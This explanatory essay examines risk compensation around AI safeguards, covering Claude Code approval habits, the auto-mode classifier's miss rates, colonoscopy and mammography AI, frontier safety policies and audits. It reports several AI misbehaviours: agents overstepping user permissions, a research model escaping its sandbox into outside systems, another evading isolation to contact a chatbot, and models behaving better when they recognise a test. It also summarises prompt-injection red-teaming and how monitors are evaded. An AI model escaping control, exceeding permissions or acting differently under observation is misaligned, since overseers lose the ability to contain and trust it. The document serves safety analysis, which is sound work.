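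Experience changes how people supervise the agent. Blockchain News, summarising an Anthropic study from February 2026, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share passes 40 percent by the time they have had 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.)

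Experienced users may have stopped approving each step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something looks wrong, which would be a sensible use of limited attention. They could also be interrupting more turns while giving each action less scrutiny, because a turn without permission requests can be much longer and contain more mistakes. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

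The Greek Courier's repost of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have become complacent, or they may have reasonably intervened less because the model had improved. To tell which, Anthropic would have to count the mistakes people failed to stop.

### When a classifier approves instead

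In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. A classifier now makes most of the decisions that users used to make:

1. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user can review the edits later.
2. Most other actions go to the classifier. It sees the user's messages and the commands Claude wants to run, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot talk it into approving.
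3. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful. A slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions and lets through those it judges safe.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's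 history.

In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The overlap between the two checks is also informative:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught 6, so they were more likely to miss commands that the classifier had also missed. Using these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

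The average tester's check was so weak that replacing it was an improvement, but a careful reviewer could add much more. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action by hand, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The Office of Technology Assessment's warning about replacing a good check with an unreliable aid applies to users who check this carefully.

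Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions may not be typical. If the software flagged harmless auto-mode sessions more readily, the harmful share would be lower in auto mode even if the two modes were equally safe.

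Outside testers also attacked the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found weaknesses that Anthropic then corrected, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Another company, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Even without auto mode, only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded, so that result is mostly due to the models' own resistance.

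In auto mode, Claude runs nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Business customers who adopted it submit about 25 percent more code changes. Anthropic wanted both effects, but a critic would also expect risk compensation to lead to more unsupervised work.

### Doctors with and without the machine

Medical researchers have measured how well people perform with an AI aid and, in one case, how well they perform without the aid after getting used to it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Performance is usually measured as the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

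In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The doctors may have lost some of their skill, or the habit of searching hard.

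The review treats this as an early signal. The researchers did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, so differences in patients or season may have affected the result. The review's search also found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

Doctors do better while the software is on. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, reported a detection rate of 59.1 percent with AI and 46.6 percent without it. The gain was statistically significant only among doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies. AI may also help trainees learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), trainees who had learned with AI later scored better on quality measures, but the study included only six doctors.

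A clinic could therefore gain in some examinations and lose in others. Suppose AI adds 12.5 percentage points wherever doctors use it, as in Denmark, and costs 6 points wherever they don't, as in Poland. If *s* is the share of examinations with AI, the clinic finds more adenomas overall when

12.5*s* > 6(1 − *s*),

which means when *s* is above about 32 percent. This is only a rough guide, because the two countries' detection rates were very different to begin with. The gain may also be smaller in ordinary practice. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* cites recent studies of everyday use that question it. If the gain were only 3 points, the clinic would need to use AI in two-thirds of its examinations to come out ahead.

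The largest trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), followed about 106,000 women in breast screening in Sweden. Radiologists using AI found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, although that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, AI had also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

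The Swedish trial is strong evidence that people can rely on a machine, do less work and still perform better. It doesn't contradict the Polish result, because it did not test how well the radiologists would read images if the software failed after months of use.

### Safeguards as grounds for release

Many AI companies have written safety policies that tie the decision to release a more capable model to safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI research and evaluation organisation METR, lists commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the company has protections in place. Under such a commitment, a company that has the protections in place may go ahead.

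Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends which safeguards are enough, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

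Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision of the framework included an exception. The company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The rival's decision would then help justify the release, regardless of how well the safeguards worked.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI set out the stronger safeguards that a release would require.

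OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes what changes at each step. During research, OpenAI keeps the model off the internet and monitors it, because it does not yet trust the model's behaviour. Staff then use the model, which now has access to the internet and to the company's internal messages and source code. At that point the company relies less on isolation and more on the model behaving well. A safety review has to approve each step, so a model that passes is given more freedom.

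The evidence for such reviews is still immature. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. But the company calls full safety cases, like those in traditional engineering, an "aspirational north star" and admits matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also call the debate about safety cases for advanced AI "nascent".

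OpenAI has also paused work because its safeguards fell short. In July 2026, one of its research models broke out of its closed environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until it had tested its safeguards further. Its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A company that only wanted an excuse to release would be unlikely to have accepted these delays and the extra computing. But OpenAI tightened its rules after the model broke out, so it had been relying too much on isolation until then.

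Whether such trust is justified depends on why nothing terrible has happened so far. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards or to training the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

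That explanation matters a great deal for the next release. For serious harm to occur, a model has to attempt something harmful, be able to carry it out, and get past the safeguards:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(able) × P(safeguards fail).

If the product is small mainly because the second factor is small, a more capable model can increase the product by raising that factor, even if the other two stay the same. In that case, a record without disasters gives little information about the safeguards. Similarly, Patriot crews shot down no friendly aircraft in 1991, but they were under orders not to fire at aircraft at all.

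Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from unknown and pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" and acknowledges that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

### Total harm and harm per use

Developers accused of becoming bolder because of safeguards can reasonably reply that safeguards are meant to let people do more at the same risk. Better brakes allow trains to run faster, and a railway that kept its old speed limits after fitting them would waste much of their value. Similarly, AI allowed the Swedish radiologists to read fewer images, and the women they screened were no worse off.

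But "the same risk" can mean the same risk each time someone uses the system or the same risk overall. As with air strikes, total harm can rise even though each use is safer. The figures below are invented:

| | Tasks | Harmful mistakes per 1,000 tasks | Total harmful mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| With the safeguard, modest growth | 1,250 | 4 | 5 |
| With the safeguard, large growth | 4,000 | 4 | 16 |

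In the last two rows, the safeguard makes each task 2.5 times safer. Total harm still rises if the safeguard leads people to do more than 2.5 times as many tasks as before, which happens only in the last row.

Auto mode seems to pass this test, though the data are poor. If the flagged sessions were typical, serious harm became about 2.6 times rarer per session, and a 25 percent increase in code changes would be far too small to offset that. The time between interruptions rose ninefold, but use need not have risen as much, since Claude could do the same amount of work with fewer pauses. Use is also growing for other reasons, and that growth doesn't count against auto mode. Anthropic found that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

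For a new model, the calculation also has to include what the model can do, because a more capable model can lead to more successful attacks even if its safeguards stop more attempts. Suppose criminals try to misuse each of two models 1,000 times. The old model's safeguards stop 90 percent of the attempts, and 1 percent of the remaining 100 succeed, so there is one successful attack. The new model's safeguards stop 99 percent, but the model is so capable that half of the remaining ten attempts succeed, so there are five successful attacks.

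Whether the new safeguards increased or reduced attacks depends on what the company would have done without them. If it would have withheld the new model, they led to four extra attacks. If it would have released the model with the old safeguards, 50 attacks would have succeeded, and the new safeguards prevented 45 of them. A company under heavy pressure from rivals is closer to the second case, which is one reason critics and developers can disagree about whether the safeguards on the same release did any good.

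A rise in total harm may still be worth accepting if the new model does enough good. A company can't establish this just by showing that each use has become safer, because it also has to weigh the total harm against the benefits. The people who lose their savings to a cyber attack may also not be the ones who benefit from faster programming.

### Test cases, measurements and audits

Planting test cases among the real ones can help keep human reviewers alert. Airport security staff rarely see a real bomb, and people searching for something rare tend to miss it. Many airports therefore use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and then notifies the screener that the weapon was inserted.

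Wolfe and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested the idea behind this on 125 newly trained American screeners, who searched simulated bags. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when at most 5 percent did. After a period of frequent threats, with feedback on their answers, they also did better when threats became rare again. The study doesn't show how long the improvement lasts or whether it would be as large for experienced screeners.

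A company could do the same with permission requests. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a programmer answers 100 a day, he meets a dangerous one about every 100 working days. Planting one request a day would raise the rate to about one in 100, and he would learn afterwards whether he had caught it. The software would have to block planted commands from running even if he approved them. Too many tests could also annoy users into switching the requests off.

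Planted cases measure performance as well, if there are enough of them. A reviewer who catches all of 20 test cases could still be missing up to about 14 percent of dangerous requests. After 300 without a miss, the upper limit is about 1 percent. (Both limits are at the usual 95 percent level of confidence.)

Companies can test automatic safeguards in the same way. OpenAI, for example, has its strongest models continually try to break out of its research environment. Testing a model's behaviour is harder, because the model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's risk report lists this problem among its limitations.

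It is most useful to measure the person and the machine together, as the Swedish trial did. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, according to 日本時事新聞, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert.

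OpenAI has since built a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It doesn't shorten the time people take to give the order, which was probably most of the delay in September. The system now also stops a job automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which removes the human delay in those cases. For other alerts, a realistic drill would measure the time from the first forbidden action to the halt.

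Some safeguards leave the final decision to the user. When OpenAI restored limited access to a model it had paused, it added a monitor that can interrupt long sessions, but the user may then let the model continue, according to IT Brief New Zealand. If users overrode most of the warnings, a test of the monitor alone would overstate the protection. Hospitals that use AI, by contrast, should occasionally test their doctors without the software, so that they notice any loss of skill before the software fails.

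A company that has spent months preparing a release has an incentive to find its safeguards good enough. Independent audits address this bias, and METR's reviews show that an outsider can reach a different conclusion. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered a February 2026 report, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

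The value of an audit depends on the auditor's access and independence. For the October review of misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November review, METR had extensive private data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

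OpenAI supports California bills that would create a system for independent safety assessments and set standards for AI auditors. Those standards could require auditors to estimate total harm and to check whether a model's low risk comes from its safeguards or from its limited capabilities. They would matter more if an unfavorable audit could delay a release. Under OpenAI's current framework, the company's leaders can overrule even its own safety group.
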